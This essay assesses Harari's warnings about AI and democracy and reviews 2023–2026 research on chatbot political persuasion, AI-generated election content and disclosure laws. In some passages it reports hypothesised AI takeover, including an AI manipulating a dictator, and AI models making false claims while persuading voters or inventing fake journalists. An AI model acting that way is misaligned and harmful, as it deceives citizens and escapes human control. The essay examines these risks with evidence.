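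Harari replies that his rules would leave human speech alone. That is convincing for a rule requiring bots to identify themselves, since an official only has to establish whether an account belongs to a person. Making companies liable for their algorithms gives the state more discretion, because someone has to decide which recommendations did harm. A government that can punish a company for promoting a post has some influence over what citizens read.

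Harari shares Lemieux's fear of concentrated power. He told Gardels that the constant danger in a democracy is that the centre will use its power to gather more, and that elections cannot prevent this without independent courts and media. AI might favour dictatorships, because it can process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

In 2023 Harari argued that authoritarian regimes would contain the chaos from AI more easily than democracies, but by 2024 he no longer thought that dictators could feel safe. He warned them that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens. He argued that an AI could take control of a dictatorship by manipulating just one paranoid man.

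### Harari's reliability as a guide

Some critics object to Harari's method. Immerwahr (2024) wrote in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, a review of "Nexus" for The Atlantic, that Harari is what Silicon Valley would like a chatbot to be, because he searches libraries for patterns and "boils all of history down to bullet points". Gardels told Harari, as a compliment, that he was like a large language model. Harari's influence makes any errors matter more. Immerwahr notes that Bill Gates endorsed "Sapiens", Mark Zuckerberg promoted it, and Jeff Bezos had two of Harari's books on a nearly empty shelf when he testified to Congress by video.

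Some claims in Harari's talks are too sweeping. On 5 October 2026 he told a London audience that there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). But the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, can make a dog bite. Harari himself told Gardels that nuclear physicists in Iran and Israel take orders from experts in theology, so knowing more does not always put someone in charge. In Davos he compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who took over Britain after King Vortigern invited them there in the fifth century. That story comes from writers who lived generations later, and historians doubt much of it.

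In his defence, Harari has four researchers and sometimes admits what he does not know. For example, he had written nothing about AI in Gaza because he was not sure of the facts. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who hosted the London event, is sceptical of people who predict doom from AI, but credits him with recognising the threat from Silicon Valley when she interviewed him in 2015.

A poor comparison with Vortigern also doesn't affect how persuasive chatbots are, but it is a reason to check Harari's claims about persuasion and trust against research instead of accepting them on his authority.

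### What Harari changed and added in 2026

The main new idea in Davos was that AI systems might become legal persons. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, as are rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Harari pointed out that human executives or trustees have always made decisions for them, whereas an AI could soon run a company by itself. If the United States recognised such companies, other countries would have to admit them or cut themselves off from part of the American financial system.

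In 2023 Harari said that labelling or removing bots would not restrict free speech, because only humans have that right. In Davos he listed freedom of speech among the rights a legal person can hold, so a country that recognised AIs as legal persons would weaken his defence of labelling or removing bots.

Harari also described AI systems as immigrants who will take jobs, change the culture and probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States. The moderator, neuroscientist Irene Tracey, suggested that people might still value human work even when machines do it better, since a robot that outran Usain Bolt would impress them less than he does. Harari thought the comparison failed because people define themselves by their ability to think, not by how fast they run.

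In August Harari discussed Elon Musk's predictions with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. He agreed with Musk that AI will probably surpass people and take control within ten years if current trends continue, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026). He did not agree that this is inevitable. In the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he calls such talk irresponsible and mocks Musk, the richest man in the world, for asking what he could possibly do about it.

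Harari also revised his account of trust in that interview. In 2023, his comparison of fake people to forged banknotes implied that they would make everyone distrust everyone else. He now says that trust is moving from people to AI. People who distrust editors still get their news from the algorithms that choose their social media posts, and people who distrust bankers put their faith in cryptocurrencies. He expects the same shift in finance more broadly, as AI creates instruments so complicated that nobody can explain a crash to the president. The news feed is a reasonable example, but cryptocurrency is a poor one. He describes it as money made by AI, but programmers wrote the rules that Bitcoin and similar currencies follow.

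Harari's dates have become earlier but not more precise. In September 2023 Fortune quoted him as saying that AI would very likely "eat up all of human culture" in the next few years. A year later he called ChatGPT an amoeba and expected the AI equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus rex in 2040 or 2050. The ten years he gave The Economist would end in 2036. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him from the same conversation as saying that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds". ИноСМИ's summary turns this into a possible loss of human control that year. The remark is conditional, and the thresholds are undefined, so nobody will be able to check in 2028 whether they have been crossed. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in October how much time was left to act, he said that "nobody has any idea".

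He also told Ressa that he was not calling for AI development to stop or pause, although he had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. He wanted companies to use existing AI in medicine and transport rather than race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek agrees with Harari's starting point, that language is becoming independent of the people who used to speak it, but in *HARARI’S 2030s* (2026) he predicts that the world of 2030 will be unrecognisable even to those who share Harari's vision of it.

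Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's work on AI, has discussed these questions with Harari at least twice. The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), filmed in London on 11 September 2023, is a debate about how people can control AI and whether it could ever have agency. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), which Microsoft published on 18 November 2026, is another conversation between them, about whether much greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand.

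Suleyman puts more weight than Harari on what technology gives ordinary people. Gardels read Harari a passage in which Suleyman wrote that the internet concentrates power in a few hubs but also empowers billions, so that there is only one Google but anyone can build a website. Harari accepted that networks can work either way, but said that AI makes centralisation far more efficient. Suleyman has also asked for some regulation. InternetUA reports that in June 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind urged Congress to tighten controls on orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous pathogen. Though narrow, this request counts against Harari's complaint that everyone in the industry treats the outcome as inevitable.

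### The factual questions

How far to trust governments with AI is partly a matter of values, but much of the rest of the dispute depends on facts. MarkW and Dylan disagree about whether a chatbot can change the political opinions of people who were not already looking for its message, and Harari's argument requires that change to be large and lasting. His account of trust depends on whether people who learn that fakes are common doubt genuine news as well, go back to sources they know, or turn to AI. His comparison of AI to a tax lawyer holds only if officials rarely overrule AI's recommendations.

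## What the evidence shows about AI and public conversation

Since Harari's warning, researchers have tested chatbots on tens of thousands of people, and the United States has held two national elections in which campaigns could use generative AI.

### How far conversations with AI change opinions

Harari's argument requires chatbots to cause large, lasting changes in political opinions. It would be much weaker if the changes faded within days or were no greater than a human stranger could produce.

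Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a group who had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5, in conversations that typically took about nine minutes. Talking to the models was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the models had written. This supports Harari's view that bots that can converse are more dangerous than older bots that only reposted.

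The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims. They moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence, and by 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to supply facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March version of GPT-4o. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* that a bot needing a million facts will "run out of good ones".

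The false claims seem to be a by-product of this rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. That is only mildly reassuring, because a campaign that wants as many claims as possible has little reason to check them.

AI can persuade people without being the kind of system that Harari said only a few corporations and governments could build. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model chose the most promising one. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

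People may hold a preference for a candidate more firmly than an opinion about policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this during three election campaigns. In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That is roughly four times the average effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbot arguing for Trump had a smaller effect, which was 1.51 points according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, though Gabriela Czarnek told Polskie Radio it was 2.3. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, with 1,530 and 2,118 people, shifts reached up to 10 points.

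All the participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The fake people Harari warns about would hide this. The experiments therefore don't reproduce the deception he fears, but they do suggest that chatbots can persuade people without it.

The most recent and demanding test of AI against skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

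| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also largely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

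Most of the change disappeared, though some of the AI's effect lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A 1.9-point effect means that average agreement was 1.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, not that 1.9 percent of people changed sides.

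*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can also have sizable effects on what people do, as distinct from what they think. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

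These results strongly support Harari's claim that a machine can out-argue people. They give weaker support to his fear of lasting influence, but they measure what remains after a single conversation, and he was thinking of bots that talk to a voter for months. The participants were also paid, whereas in ordinary life people can close the window. Both research teams doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a machine. On Econlib, MarkW made this point about attention, and the experiments don't resolve it.

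### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Evidence that AI content was plentiful and changed votes would confirm Harari's prediction for the 2024 American presidential race. If there was little AI content, or voters ignored it, he was wrong at least about the date.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intention to deceive in 39 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to imitate without AI. A hired impersonator could have recorded one of the best-known fakes, a phone call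 in which Joe Biden's cloned voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election, found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

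This is good evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about bots posing as people, because WIRED could only collect cases that somebody had noticed, and a bot that passes for a person goes unnoticed. The cost comparison also works better for recordings than for conversations, because paying someone to argue with one voter every evening for months would cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

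American campaigns used much more AI in the November 2026 midterms. Wesleyan Media Project researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals in the ads they track (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). They had found 33 ads using AI by May and at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them, and they called this an undercount. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) put the tally at 220 ads and at least $137 million by mid-October.

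After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 at most. The boom Harari expected in 2024 therefore came two years later in paid advertising. AI-generated ads were still a small part of political advertising, since advertisers had already spent almost $3 billion on political ads of all kinds by 9 August, according to *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

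The ads do not seem to have won the election for the side that used them most. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of them, and Republicans suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won the Texas Senate race for the Democrats. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) draws the obvious conclusion in its headline, but election results can't prove it, because the president was unpopular and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Ads are also one-way messages, which were the weaker format in the persuasion experiments.

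Fake people appeared in 2026, though not in the billions Harari spoke of. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an October report from OpenAI that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that legitimate outlets had published some of this work because it seemed authentic. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what Harari described. It is unknown how many votes any of this changed.

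Harari's comparison of fake people to forged banknotes implies that voters will begin to doubt genuine messages too, but there is less evidence about this. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts worried about this loss of trust. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites earlier research in which candidates' use of AI content led to distrust of elections and democracy in general, beyond any harm to the candidates themselves. These findings fit Harari's account but don't measure how much trust Americans have lost.

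### Attachment to chatbots

Researchers could test Harari's claim about the political power of intimacy by giving some people a chatbot companion for several months, then having it argue for a policy. A second group would hear the case for the same policy from a chatbot they had never used. If Harari is right, the companions should change many more minds than the unfamiliar chatbots.

The cases of Blake Lemoine and the Replika user in San Diego don't provide such a test, because neither involved an attempt to change anyone's political views.

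The persuasion experiments tested some elements of intimacy, such as knowing about the other person, and the results don't favour Harari. Hackenburg and colleagues used several methods to give models information about participants, including their earlier opinions and, for some models, their age, gender and party. On average this added only 0.43 points to the persuasion effect. They also told some models to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. This worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

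The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, people rated it as more human, but it was less persuasive. Ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much as ratings of its arguments.

All of these conversations were between strangers and lasted minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows. Attachment might also matter simply because it leads to repeated contact. The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off within months, and most people won't seek out a political argument with a machine, but someone who talks to a companion every day gives it many chances to return to a subject. Intimacy would then increase influence by getting attention rather than by making each message more persuasive. This route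 to the influence Harari fears is plausible but so far hypothetical.

### AI as a help to discussion

Harari's essay treats AI mainly as an intruder in the public conversation. If AI can also help citizens talk to one another, his warning applies to particular uses of AI rather than to machines that have mastered language in general. His case would be stronger if AI made discussions worse even when its designers were trying to improve them.

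Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested how AI affects political conversation in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, published in October 2023, five months after Harari's essay. They paired people for online conversations about a divisive political topic and gave one person in some pairs an AI assistant. The assistant read the conversation and suggested ways to word that person's next message, which they could accept, change or ignore. People whose partners had the assistant thought the conversation was better, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither side's policy positions changed.

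That last result matters because the AI helped with a conversation without trying to persuade anyone or taking part under a false name. People still talked to people, so the experiment is compatible with Harari's view of democracy and with his rule that bots should not pose as humans. It also required someone to install the assistant and want to use it, and the people who most enjoy insulting their opponents online may be the least likely to do so.

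Other projects use AI to inform voters directly. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a set of instructions for existing chatbots, meant to help people understand the choices in a primary. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, adjust to what a voter already knows and work in dozens of languages. It can also state falsehoods confidently or favor one side. The designers try to prevent both through their instructions.

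The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections. That counts against the idea that AI naturally produces new QAnons. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is genuine may get a bad answer.

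It is hard to say when this kind of influence is good for democracy, since a voter who learns something may reasonably change her mind. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing how people's views change after talking to an AI with how they change in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue together before giving their opinions. By that standard, a chatbot is less worrying if it shifts people's views as a good discussion would have, rather than toward what its owner wants.

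### Disclosure laws

Harari's main remedy was a law requiring AI to identify itself, and some such laws exist. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or make a sale, so Harari was not quite right to say in Geneva that governments had no laws against counterfeiting people. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

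American laws on political ads differ from state to state, which leaves many ads with no disclosure at all, according to Franz and Ridout (2026) in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. Anonymous bot operators are likely to comply less than campaigns, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect.

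Even a disclosure law that everyone obeyed might not make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not weaken its effect, and voters in the experiments of Lin and colleagues changed their preferences although they knew they were talking to an AI. A label would still let people avoid bots and give them less reason to suspect every stranger of being one. These benefits were the other half of Harari's case for disclosure, and the experiments did not test them.

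Warning people that an AI may have instructions to persuade them may work better than telling them only that they are talking to an AI, as Harari's proposed rule would have done. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, most of whom talked to a model that argued against their view. Some first read a warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may therefore give biased or selective information. In the second study, some also learned which side the model would take. The warnings gave people some protection.
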